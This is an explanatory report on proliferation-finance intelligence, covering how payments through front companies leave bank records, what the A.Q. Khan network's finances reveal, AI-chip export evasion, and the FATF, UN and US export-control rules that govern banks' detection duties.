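# Proliferation-Finance Intelligence: Tracing Payments Behind Front Companies, from Nuclear Procurement to AI Chips

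## What proliferation financing is and what records a payment leaves

Proliferation financing means raising, moving or providing money for weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological), for the missiles and other systems that deliver them, or for the goods used to make them. A government under embargo can seldom buy a finished weapon, so its agents buy components. Many of these are "dual-use" goods that also have civilian uses, such as vacuum pumps, carbon fibre or machine tools. The agents buy them from ordinary manufacturers, who expect a bank transfer. A stranger who offered cash for machining equipment would arouse suspicion, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) noted in its *Proliferation Financing Report* (2008). FATF is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing.

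Most purchases therefore pass through banks, which keep records. Proliferation-finance intelligence is the use of those records, together with company registers, customs data and other sources, to find out who paid for the goods and who owns or controls the companies that bought them.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

FATF uses two definitions of proliferation financing. FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021) sets out the broad one, and *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) carries it over. This definition covers "raising, moving, or making available funds, other assets or other economic resources" for weapons proliferation. It includes delivery systems, and dual-use goods when the purpose is illegitimate. It applies to any country, and nobody involved has to be on a sanctions list.

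FATF defines "proliferation financing risk" narrowly, as "strictly and only" the chance that someone breaches, fails to implement or evades the sanctions in Recommendation 7, one of its standards. Those sanctions oblige states to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN has designated, and to stop money from reaching them or anyone acting for them. A breach can occur because a bank uses an outdated sanctions list and lets a designated company open an account. In evasion, the company deliberately hides behind someone else's name.

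Recommendation 7 covers two UN sanctions regimes, for North Korea and Iran. In June 2025 FATF still described Iran as outside the narrow definition. Security Council resolutions on Iran from 2006 to 2010 took effect again on 27 September 2025, and a month later FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* placed them back under Recommendation 7.

FATF's standards require governments and banks to assess and reduce the narrow risk, and FATF's examiners check whether they do. Looking for the broader kind is optional. In 2003, for example, Asher Karni, a trader in South Africa, bought 200 triggered spark gaps, fast electrical switches that can detonate a nuclear device, from a company in Massachusetts and sent them on to Pakistan through Dubai. The payment for those switches was proliferation financing in the broad sense. The same purchase today would fall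 outside the narrow sense unless somebody on the UN's North Korean or Iranian lists was behind it, and a bank could meet every FATF requirement on proliferation without looking for such purchases.

National rules can be broader. The US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* covers Russia and Pakistan as well as North Korea and Iran. The international bodies concerned have no common definition of proliferation financing, and FATF wants an official one in its glossary within five years because the differences between countries hinder cooperation.

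### Raising, moving and spending

The US Treasury looks for people who "raise, move, or use funds" to acquire goods, technology or expertise. These three activities leave different evidence. North Korea raised money in February 2025 by stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit. It has also moved money with the help of an official at a Russian bank, who arranged accounts for two UN-designated North Korean banks at MRB Bank, in the Georgian region of South Ossetia, and coordinated the delivery of millions of dollars and roubles in banknotes to them. As an example of using funds, FATF describes a buyer who acquired magnets suitable for centrifuge bearings through front companies and an intermediary. The magnets cost more than $4 million, and the intermediary paid through several banks in a third country, partly in cash and partly by letter of credit.

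Investigators who trace purchases mostly study how a state moves and spends money. Starting from a suspicious shipment, they work back from the payments the seller received to the account that funded them, and then to whoever controlled that account. How the state earned the money is usually a separate inquiry, because funds from many sources mix on the way and a payment for magnets doesn't show the theft or coal sale that may have funded it.

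### Front companies and shell companies

The company that pays for the goods is seldom the one that wants them. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by FATF and the Egmont Group of national financial intelligence units, defines a shell company as one with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities or employees. It defines a front company as a fully functioning business that serves to disguise illicit financial activity. It also describes shelf companies, which their founders register and leave dormant so that a later user can acquire an older company.

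Usage of "front company" varies. In 2008 FATF applied the term both to companies with real operations and to those with only a fictitious business and address. This wider usage, which includes shells, suits tracing because an analyst who sees an unfamiliar name in a payment cannot tell at first which kind of company it is.

The two kinds look different in account statements. Shells are quick to set up, and FATF finds that their owners often use them only briefly, to move money for one or a few transactions. A shell's account would show large sums moving in and out and little sign of wages or rent. A front with real customers is harder to spot, because the illicit purchase is hidden among hundreds of legitimate ones and the bank has good reason to consider the firm an ordinary client. Honest exporters also use intermediaries routinely, so the presence of a middleman proves very little.

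### A $2 million payment, step by step

Suppose that a trading firm in Hong Kong buys electronic equipment from a distributor in the United States for $2 million.

1. The firm instructs its bank in Hong Kong to pay the distributor, and enters an invoice number in the space for remarks. The bank takes the money from the firm's account.
2. The Hong Kong bank has no direct access to the American payment system. It keeps a dollar account at a correspondent bank in New York, and it sends that bank a payment message over SWIFT, the network that banks use for cross-border instructions.
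3. The correspondent checks the names in the message against sanctions lists, deducts $2 million from the Hong Kong bank's account and passes the payment on to the distributor's bank through a domestic interbank system.
4. The distributor's bank credits the distributor, whose staff match the invoice number to an order and release the goods, if they have not shipped them already.

The correspondent has never met the trading firm and relies on its own customer, the Hong Kong bank, to have checked who the firm is. In 2008 FATF found that most banks, when reviewing such a relationship, did not specifically ask whether the foreign bank's controls could detect proliferation financing. The correspondent is another step removed when accounts are "nested", meaning that a third bank sends its own customers' payments through the Hong Kong bank's account. The US Treasury lists nested accounts and the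 dollar's central place in world trade among the country's weak points. The dollar's role also helps investigators, because two companies operating entirely outside America will usually leave a record at an American bank if they settle in dollars.

What each bank can see in this example, and what the message itself carries, comes to the following.

| | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment message | Names and account details of payer and payee; their banks; amount, currency and date; a reference; a short free-text field | Customs code; end user; beneficial owner; often any description of the goods |
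| Firm's bank in Hong Kong | The message; the firm's registration papers, directors, stated owner and line of business; its account history | Customs code; reliable knowledge of the end user; the seller's records |
| US correspondent | The message; its file on the Hong Kong bank; other payments through the same account | The firm's customer file; customs code; end user |
| Distributor's bank | The payment details; the distributor's customer file and account history | The buyer's ownership; customs code; end user |

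Payment records often reveal little about the goods being bought. Governments write many trade restrictions in terms of Harmonised System codes, the numbers customs officers use to classify goods. *Decoding Sanctions*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, points out that financial transactions do not use these codes. The free-text field in a SWIFT message, field 70, exists to help money reach the right place. A payer may write "electronic parts" there, or only an invoice number. Even a full description might not help, since it often takes an engineer to tell a sensitive pump from a harmless one.

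The money also doesn't have to take the same route as the goods. In an example from RUSI, microprocessors leave the United States ostensibly for Malaysia and end up in Russia, while the payment goes through Germany. A bank in Frankfurt would see a payer and a payee and have no reason to suspect a link to Russia. Sanctions screening therefore concentrates on whether the parties are on a list and where they are located.

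Banks do have one rough substitute for a description of the goods, which is the customer's industry. They record it when they take on a business customer, often using a code from the UN's classification that distinguishes, for example, a wholesaler of electronic components from a furniture importer. The RUSI commentary calls for governments to publish the industry codes that correspond to restricted goods, so that banks can pick out customers to examine more closely. It acknowledges that many of the middlemen are general trading companies and may deliberately stay out of high-risk categories. General traders have their own code, but it covers many innocent firms, so a bank would have to narrow them down by ownership and geography.

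### What a letter of credit adds

The payment above was on open account if the distributor shipped before the firm paid, or in advance if the firm paid first. In both cases the buyer and seller exchange the invoice and shipping papers directly, and the banks only transfer funds. In 2008 FATF cited an estimate that about 80% of world trade did not use letters of credit or similar arrangements. The figure is old, but the RUSI commentary reports that in 2026 banks still do not routinely receive the full export-control paperwork, especially in open-account trade.

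A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller produces specified documents. If the two companies had used one, the Hong Kong firm would have asked its bank to issue it to the distributor. The distributor would have shipped the goods and presented the documents to a bank, normally one in its own country. That bank or the Hong Kong firm's bank would have checked them against the letter's terms and then paid. The Hong Kong firm would have repaid its bank and received the documents, which it might need to claim the shipment.

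The bank therefore holds more documents. The commercial invoice gives quantities, prices and both parties' addresses. The transport document gives the places of loading and unloading, the date, the consignee and a general description of the cargo. The file may also include an insurance certificate naming the ship, a certificate of origin and a packing list. Documentary collection, an intermediate method, sends similar papers through the banks, but the banks do not promise to pay and have no duty to authenticate what they forward.

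Banks examine trade documents "on their face" and almost never inspect the goods. A front company can also split a deal between two banks. In one American case that FATF describes, the real buyer opened a letter of credit in favour of a front company, which used it to obtain a second letter of credit from another bank for the true supplier, so neither bank had the whole deal in its files. Once the front company had the documents, it changed the shipping instructions and the goods went on to the real buyer.

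Letters of credit feature in most of the cases that FATF collected in 2008, but FATF found no evidence that they are more open to abuse than other payment methods, and it thought plain transfers were harder to detect. Letters of credit more likely appear so often because cases with more paperwork are easier to find and reconstruct. FATF also acknowledged that the telling features emerged in later investigation and would not have given banks a meaningful basis for reporting a suspicion at the time. This suggests that payment records are more useful for explaining a purchase after someone has noticed it than for identifying a suspicious one.

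### Who does the work

Bank compliance staff are the first to handle the records. They identify customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), screen names against sanctions lists and watch accounts for unusual activity. They report suspicious payments, in the United States through a suspicious activity report, and do not have to establish what crime is involved.

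The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit, which compares it with reports from other banks. The American unit is FinCEN, part of the Treasury. In November 2023, FinCEN and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked banks to include the phrase FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT in reports about suspected evasion of US export controls, so that analysts could find those reports (FinCEN and BIS, 2023). The phrase is for cases unrelated to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which earlier alerts had covered. BIS uses such reports in its own investigations, according to *Export controls evasion is target of new tool*, an account of the notice by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

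BIS, its counterparts abroad and customs services hold much of the information that banks lack. Licensing officers decide whether an item may leave the country and who may receive it. Customs officers have the tariff code and the declared recipient, and they can inspect the goods. Intelligence agencies may know that a trader buys for a particular missile programme, which no bank could work out from a payment. However, they can share such knowledge only selectively, and prosecutors can use it in court only in some circumstances. Sanctions offices, such as the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, designate the people and companies involved, and prosecutors bring charges.

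The Karni case shows that few of these steps need to begin at a bank. Agents from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security learned of his order in July 2003 and persuaded the manufacturer to disable the switches before they left Massachusetts. The agents then let the shipment go ahead. Police arrested Karni when he arrived in Denver for a skiing holiday on 1 January 2004, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

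### AI accelerators

AI accelerators are the chips on which developers train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They commonly cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and buyers order them in bulk. The United States restricts their export and allows some sales only under licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster argues in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) that this increases the pressure to police illicit purchases. The buying methods look familiar in the cases described by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), which include an indictment over a front company in Thailand that acquired chips for China, and a separate network behind at least $160 million of exports to mainland China and Hong Kong. Buying such chips is proliferation financing, even in the broad sense, only if they are meant for a weapons programme. A bank that looks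 only for the UN-listed parties in Recommendation 7 would have no reason to stop the payment, which leaves only export-control law and the general duty to report suspicious transactions.

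## How the A.Q. Khan network was paid and what could be traced

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's programme to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the form of uranium a bomb needs. In the 1970s he began assembling suppliers, many of them European, to equip it. Later he and some of those suppliers sold centrifuges and weapon designs abroad. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) names Iran, Libya and North Korea as the main customers but gives no price for the North Korean deal. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan who ran a family computer business in Dubai, handled Khan's money. After the network was exposed in 2003, Tahir gave a long account to the Malaysian police, which is the only source for some of the payments.

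### Pakistan's own purchases

Pakistan had little industry that could make centrifuge parts, so Khan's laboratory bought them abroad through cover companies. Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan report by Pakistan ISI*, a text attributed to Pakistan's military intelligence service, places such companies in Kuwait, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Britain, Germany, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The buyers met their suppliers in Dubai, which had no customs formalities and "no financial impediments". The text excuses nearly everything Khan did, so its figures need support from other sources.

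Court papers document a few of the orders. The exhibits in *United States v. Arshad Pervez*, the 1987 prosecution of a Canadian businessman accused of buying for Pakistan, include an American steelmaker's application to export about 25 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuge rotors. The price was $4.70 a pound, or about $260,000 in total. In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser, a German who ran Krisch Engineering near Johannesburg, admitted making and exporting three autoclaves for Pakistan's weapons programme in 1994 and 1995. He also admitted forging order forms to obtain vacuum equipment, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *S v Gerhard Wisser* (2007). A bank that asked for the equipment's paperwork could have received the same forgeries.

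Suspicion about who financed such purchases has centred on the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in a fraud scandal in 1991. US senators Kerry and Brown (1992) investigated the bank in *The BCCI Affair*. A passage reprinted by The Insider, a Zimbabwean news site, describes $10 million in grants in the late 1980s to a private science institute in Pakistan directed by A.Q. Khan. It says some experts believed the institute was the headquarters of the bomb programme. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that BCCI's Pakistani foundation had cut other projects to fund the institute, which is named after Ghulam Ishaq Khan, then Pakistan's president and a member of the foundation's board.

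The evidence for the grant is therefore fairly good, but the inference from it is weak. The enrichment programme already had a plant at Kahuta and had been buying abroad for a decade, and an engineering institute has ordinary uses for $10 million. The senators add that other BCCI officials were assisting Pakistanis in the same period. That charge is more serious, but the grant is not evidence for it. To show that BCCI paid for centrifuge parts, an investigator would need a transfer or a letter of credit in favour of a named supplier.

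### Cash from Iran

Iran appears to have become Khan's first major customer in 1987. According to the text that Fox News published, the Iranians gave $5 million to Farooq, Tahir's uncle, who managed a trading company in Dubai. Farooq put part of it into an account he had opened under the fictitious name Haider Zaman, which Tahir and Khan could later draw on. If that is true, a bank had a record of money Khan controlled, but under a name that anyone looking for him would not have recognized.

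The better-known payment came in 1994 or 1995. Tahir told investigators that Khan had asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran, and that he shipped them through Dubai on an Iranian-owned merchant ship (Malaysia's Inspector General of Police, 2004). He said an Iranian paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams, which arrived in two briefcases and went to an apartment Khan used when visiting Dubai.

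Tahir's statement is the only source for the briefcases. The sale itself has some other support, because the text attributed to Pakistani intelligence also describes Tahir arranging a supply of old centrifuge parts for Iran. Cash creates a bank record only when someone deposits it, and Tahir's account does not cover what happened to the money after it reached the apartment.

### What Libya paid

Libya ordered much more. It first bought 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, and later ordered 10,000 of a newer model and a workshop to make them. Estimates of what it spent differ by a factor of twenty. The text attributed to Pakistani intelligence mentions only $5 million, given to Farooq and Tahir. Tahir told German investigators that he had handled $85 million from Libya, according to a Der Spiegel report cited in Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006). MyInd's *Pakistan caught red-handed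 again* repeats an Indian newspaper's figure of $100 million for Khan's own earnings, but gives no basis for it.

These figures measure different things, and none comes from published bank statements. The lowest cannot be the whole price, because Tahir paid several times that amount to one family of suppliers. The $85 million figure is more plausible for an order of this size, but it also relies on Tahir's account.

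One contract, with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), is much better documented. SCOPE was a small Malaysian factory owned by an oil-services group that the prime minister's son controlled. Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* describes a venture worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time, to make components for Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai. Tahir presented the parts as oil and gas equipment. He also placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant, who took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part.

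The delivery papers that the Malaysian police found do not match the contract. A packing list of August 2002 names Gulf Technical Industries, but on Tinner's instructions the shipment went to another Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. Four more shipments, between December 2002 and August 2003, went to a third firm, Aryash Trading Company. The Inspector General of Police gives the value of the order but does not identify the account that paid for it. He reports that only Tahir and Tinner knew of the arrangements for sending the goods on to Libya.

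The police cleared SCOPE's managers of knowing what they were making. That finding deserves some caution because of who controlled the parent company, though nothing in the delivery papers contradicts it.

### What the suppliers received

The firmest figures come from Switzerland. Friedrich Tinner, an engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco pleaded guilty in 2012 to aiding Libya's weapons programme. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, report from the courtroom that the judges presented evidence of 25.6 million Swiss francs in income, of which 22.5 million came from Tahir. The family had set up accounts in Liechtenstein and elsewhere. Its income also included 800,000 francs from the CIA, for which the Tinners had begun to work in 2003. The CIA hid these payments much as the network did, using a front company called Big Black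 River Technologies.

The judges suspected there was more. One judge told Marco Tinner, who had kept the family firm's accounts, that he did not believe his answers. The court could not establish the total because the Swiss government had ordered most of the accounting records destroyed.

Tahir claimed that Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who helped to produce piping for the Libyan plant, had received €28 million. *You rang, Dr Khan?*, from the British-American security think tank BASIC, reports that judges threw out that testimony and that the first trial collapsed. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* attributes the collapse to documents that the government had withheld. At the second trial, in 2008, Lerch confessed to supporting the production of the piping and was sentenced to five and a half years. The prosecutor put the price of his specialist knowledge at €3.5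 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*. That is an eighth of Tahir's figure, though it may not cover everything that his did.

Wisser admitted to receiving a €1 million commission for finding a South African workshop, Tradefin Engineering, to build the systems that would feed uranium gas through 5,832 centrifuges. German investigators, relying on Tahir, believed he had received up to ten times as much. In his plea agreement, Wisser agreed to the confiscation of €2.8 million and 6 million rand as proceeds of crime, well above his own figure but well below Tahir's. The agreement also covered the Pakistani orders, so some of that money may be unrelated to Libya.

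Wisser also said that Johan Meyer, Tradefin's co-owner, received 38 million rand (about €5 million at the time). Meyer had opened a Swiss account. The cover story was a water-purification plant for a customer in Jordan, backed by a sham contract signed by a "Professor Tahir".

Much of this evidence depends on Tahir's word. He was the source for the Malaysian police and the German investigators, and the list of court papers in ISIS's *South African Documents* includes an affidavit from him. The three countries' accounts may therefore agree because they all draw on him. He was also in detention for four years while others stood trial, and had reasons to exaggerate other people's share. The Swiss total may be an exception, since Albright and Rietz do not attribute the judges' evidence for it to him.

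### What exposed the network

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s they had indications that he was supplying Iran and North Korea. In 2003 the United States and Britain decided to act. On 4 October the authorities at Taranto in Italy searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and removed five containers. The containers held thousands of aluminium centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them.

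The lead to the cargo probably came from an informant. Urs Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*. Swiss prosecutors had evidence that the Tinner family was cooperating with American officials by 18 June 2003, and some press reports say Urs was recruited as early as 2000. Intercepted messages may also have helped, but there is little public evidence of this. The Mail & Guardian quotes a text message that Wisser sent Meyer after the seizure, telling him to destroy "the bird", meaning the plant. It doesn't explain whether anyone intercepted the message or the police found it later on a phone.

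None of these sources mentions a bank alert. The Malaysian inquiry began when officers of the CIA and Britain's MI6 visited the head of the police Special Branch on 10 November 2003. The Swiss case began with a report from the economics ministry and a domestic intelligence service, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). Financial records may still have contributed, because bank reports are confidential and an intelligence agency would have no reason to disclose that it had used them, but this would have been unusual for the time. When FATF surveyed 20 countries a few years later, none reported a conviction for proliferation financing, according to ASIS International's *Banking Against Proliferation* (2008).

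The searchers who seized the Malaysian centrifuge parts from the BBC China left centrifuge parts from Turkey on board. Informants had led the agencies to the Malaysian boxes, and a list of the payments Tahir was making might have pointed to the Turkish workshops too.

### Rebuilding the record afterwards

The network's members destroyed what records they could, but outsiders' copies survived. Urs Tinner removed his personnel file and his computer's hard disk from SCOPE in October 2003, and Wisser destroyed papers at Krisch Engineering. In 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the Washington research group that Albright heads, obtained several hundred documents from the business of SCOPE's aluminium supplier in Singapore. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) presents a few of them.

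Such papers are very informative once the names are known. One delivery note shows aluminium for motor housings going to a Swiss workshop rather than to Malaysia. A fax contains a complaint about the quality of tubes that a Swiss broker had obtained from Russia. A June 2002 invoice to Urs Tinner at SCOPE includes tubes of a high-strength alloy for centrifuge rotors, which ISIS identifies as an item on export-control lists. The Malaysian police had concluded that the aluminium SCOPE bought was not controlled, but the invoice suggests they were wrong about part of it.

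Investigators elsewhere also started with the goods and then traced the money. In one case FATF describes, French customs stopped a shipment of missile and drone equipment for Pakistan at a Paris airport and then searched the exporter. The buyer had deliberately split the order. Letters of credit covered 55% of it and passed through four branches of a Pakistani bank, while a front company in the Emirates ordered the rest and paid separately. Both sets of payments went to the same French bank, so the scheme was fairly easy to reconstruct once customs had a reason to look.

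Even then, reconstruction has limits. Swiss prosecutors sent requests for help to 18 countries. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the seized files destroyed, after American pressure over the Tinners' work for the CIA. Albright and Rietz put the number of files at about 900,000. Copies in other archives saved the main case. The prosecutors had also investigated money laundering, but by the time they filed charges, the offence was too old to prosecute.

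### What a bank would have seen in 2002

Suppose Gulf Technical Industries paid SCOPE an instalment of 3 million ringgit in late 2002. SCOPE's bank would have received about $800,000 from a company in Dubai, probably with an invoice number. The bank's file on SCOPE would have described a precision-engineering firm with some 30 employees and a parent in oil services. Dubai is a natural place to sell oil and gas parts, and even the SCOPE staff who machined the components believed that was what they were making.

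A fuller description of the goods would hardly have helped. When the Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at the country's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute, the specialists had difficulty confirming that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The bank also could not have found the buyer on a UN list of proliferators, because the sanctions resolutions on North Korea and Iran only began in 2006.

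Banks today look for red flags under standards written after 2004. SCOPE would have raised some of them, because it was a new exporter, set up around one order, selling to a company in a transhipment hub. The most telling sign was the switch from one Dubai consignee to another, but that appears in delivery papers, which a bank would not normally see in an open-account sale. An alert based on the other signs would probably have led to a call to SCOPE, whose managers would have given an honest but mistaken answer. A bank would be unlikely to stop the payment on that basis, in 2002 or now.

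FATF concluded in 2008 that banks depend on clear guidance or specific intelligence from the authorities to detect proliferation financing. SCOPE's bank could have found the payment with a routine search if an agency had given it the name of Tahir or of Gulf Technical Industries.

Banks had a better chance of noticing something wrong in other accounts than in SCOPE's. The Tinners' bankers could have asked why a computer dealer in Dubai was paying millions of francs to a family of Swiss engineers. They might also have learned that in 1990 Jordan had impounded goods that Friedrich Tinner was sending to Iraq's centrifuge programme. They at least had a reason to question him, although he would have been able to show them invoices for real machinery.

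Meyer's bank may have had the clearest sign. DW reported Wisser's claim that he understood who the customer was only when Meyer received a payment from Libya in 2003. This is hard to believe, since two Libyans had inspected the work at Tradefin the year before. But a banker with the sham Jordanian contract on file could have noticed that the money came from Libya instead of Jordan, although by then Tradefin had been working on the plant for more than three years.

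## Which rules make banks look for these payments

A banker who saw money from Libya reach Meyer's account in 2003 had no international rule on proliferation financing to apply. The UN Security Council, FATF and national governments have since written several, which differ in whom they bind and what a bank must look for. Under UN sanctions, a bank looks for particular people and companies. Under American export controls, which predate these rules, it must not knowingly pay for a forbidden shipment, whoever the buyer is. The duty to report a suspicion comes mainly from money-laundering laws and depends on whether somebody may have committed a crime.

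### UN resolutions on weapons, North Korea and Iran

The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than seven months after Italian authorities searched the BBC China. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw the financing of those attempts, and to control exports of related materials. It has no list of names, and each government decides what to require of its banks. The resolution doesn't require banks to report anything, as Fazzi points out in *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Financial Intelligence*, a 2026 article comparing British and Swiss law.

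Resolution 1718 of 2006 began the sanctions on North Korea, under which states freeze the assets of people and companies designated by name. Resolution 1874 of 2009 also covered any financial service that could contribute to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes. It called on states to apply "enhanced monitoring" to prevent such transactions, but didn't define the term.

The Iran sanctions restored in full in September 2025 come from six resolutions. Resolution 2231 replaced those resolutions in 2015, after Iran's nuclear agreement with the major powers, but included the procedure later used to bring the sanctions back.

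These resolutions bind governments, and a bank must follow the rules its own government makes to carry them out. The duty to report suspicious payments has a different origin. In 1990, FATF recommended that countries either require or permit banks to report funds they suspected came from crime. A 1999 convention against terrorist financing made reporting compulsory for the states that joined, and after the attacks of September 2001 the Security Council urged all states to join. The 2000 UN convention against organised crime requires states to treat a wide range of offences as possible sources of laundered money. Neither treaty is mainly about weapons procurement, so a bank's duty to report a suspicious purchase usually depends on whether its country's law makes the purchase, or something connected with it, a crime.

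### Recommendation 7: freezing what listed parties own

Under Recommendation 7, FATF checks whether governments have put the UN's asset freezes into practice. It expects governments to make banks freeze listed parties' assets and report both the frozen assets and any transactions those parties attempt, and to punish banks that don't comply. Governments should also have the legal power to collect information on people who meet the UN's criteria for listing. Investigators who trace a procurement network can supply that information, so their work may add names to the list that banks check.

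Once a bank knows that a customer is under sanctions, it can freeze his money without establishing what it is for. A British case shows this for sanctions on Russia, which use the same mechanism. A man under British sanctions opened an account at a British bank, and his wife paid £75,000 into it. The bank realised who he was only after the payment, then froze the money and reported him. In April 2025 he was sentenced to 40 months in prison, in Britain's first conviction for breaching the Russia sanctions.

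A front company makes the freeze much harder to apply. The freeze also covers anyone acting for a listed party, but the bank has to discover the connection, and the company's papers normally have someone else's name on them.

The return of the Iran resolutions widened Recommendation 7 without any new decision by FATF. The recommendation applies to every current Security Council resolution that freezes assets to prevent proliferation, so FATF only had to update some references. Suppose a trading company was buying guidance components for an Iranian missile manufacturer that the UN had listed before 2015. The company's payments were outside the narrow definition of proliferation financing risk in August 2025 but inside it by October, when every country that follows FATF's standards should have been requiring its banks to freeze the money. Banks in countries with their own sanctions on Iran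 may already have had to freeze it.

FATF also asks for measures against whole countries. In October 2026 it again told governments to close branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships with those banks, according to *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. For Iran it suggested measures such as restricting new branches of Iranian banks. These measures apply to North Korean and Iranian banks whether or not the banks are on a UN list, but they would not directly affect a front company that banks in Hong Kong or Dubai.

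### Recommendations 1 and 16: assessing risk and naming the payer

Until 2020, Recommendation 7 was the only FATF recommendation that referred to proliferation financing, and a bank could meet much of it by checking names. In October of that year, FATF amended Recommendation 1. Countries, banks, cryptocurrency firms, and certain other businesses and professions must now also assess proliferation financing risk, in FATF's narrow sense, and take measures in proportion to it. A parallel change to Recommendation 2 requires government agencies to share information about these risks.

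Because that risk includes evasion, a bank must ask which customers could be buying for a listed party, even if no name matches. For example, it might look more closely at a new trading company that ships machine tools to a Chinese town on the North Korean border.

There is little evidence yet of how well banks and governments do this. In its June 2025 study, FATF proposed comparing countries' risk assessments within three years, once they had more experience writing them. Fazzi cites a survey from 2019 and 2020 in which 61% of European banks said their compliance work included proliferation financing, but the answers were self-reported and the survey predates the new requirement.

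Screening and risk assessment both depend on knowing who is paying. Recommendation 16, which FATF (2025) revised in June of that year, requires payments to carry information about the payer and the payee. Under the revision, cross-border payments above $1,000 or €1,000 should include a standard set of details, such as name, address and date of birth. Card purchases of goods and services remain largely exempt. The standard now defines the payment chain as starting with the institution that takes the customer's instruction, which makes it clearer who must enter the details and who must leave them unchanged. The recipient's bank will have to check that the details in the message fit the account.

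Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes. In June 2026, FATF (2026) published draft guidance for comment. It asked banks how feasible it is to verify a payer's address from independent sources, and also asked how to stop banks' customers from using virtual account numbers to disguise the country where an account is held. Both questions matter for tracing because the payer's address and the account's location are among the few clues a correspondent bank has. The American threshold for collecting such details will not change, because FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to lower it (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

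Thresholds make little difference to purchases of industrial equipment, which are far above them. The revision should help more with payments that arrive with a missing or garbled name. It would not have helped with Gulf Technical Industries, because even a complete and accurate message in 2002 would have named a company in Dubai, not Khan or Libya.

### How many countries comply

FATF's examiners rate a country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work. By April 2025 they had rated the laws of 194 countries and territories against Recommendation 7. They found 26 (13%) fully compliant, 79 (41%) largely compliant, and 89 (46%) partly compliant or not compliant.

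The ratings for effectiveness are worse. Only 16% of the countries achieved a high or substantial level in applying the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation. The share was 45% among FATF's 38 members and 10% among the 156 countries that belong only to its regional partner bodies. This gap matters because a procurement agent can choose where to open an account. A bank in Frankfurt with good controls may still receive money from a front company whose own bank, in a country with weak controls, has never checked its customers against the UN list.

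These figures are partly out of date. The evaluations behind them took about a decade, and some countries have since changed the laws that were assessed. The figures also predate the return of the Iran sanctions. A country that dropped its Iran measures when the UN's restrictions lapsed in 2023 could have a good rating but no current law on half of what Recommendation 7 now covers.

FATF (2025) adopted the first two reports of a new round of evaluations in October, on Belgium and Malaysia. More have followed, including those on Canada and Türkiye, which FATF (2026) adopted in June. The new round gives more weight to results, and examiners now also check how countries apply the Iran sanctions. But it has covered only a small share of the 194 countries, so it can't yet change the overall picture much.

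The official definition of proliferation financing that FATF proposed in June 2025 has not visibly progressed. FIN-FSA's summaries of the three FATF plenaries in 2026 don't mention one, though most of the proposed five years remain.

### The American ban on financing a forbidden export

American export controls apply even to buyers who are not on any UN list. General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations forbids anyone to finance or otherwise service an item covered by the regulations if they know that a violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. The ban applies to people and companies of any nationality, in any country. The regulations cover goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology.

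The prohibition is old, but banks had little reason to worry about it until October 2024, when BIS published *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions*. The law firm Paul, Weiss considers the guidance the first formal indication that BIS might take action against banks, including foreign ones, for violating the regulations.

A bank's liability depends on what it knew. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS may infer it if a bank consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS accepts that exporters usually know more than banks about whether the regulations cover an item, and it designed its recommendations with that in mind.

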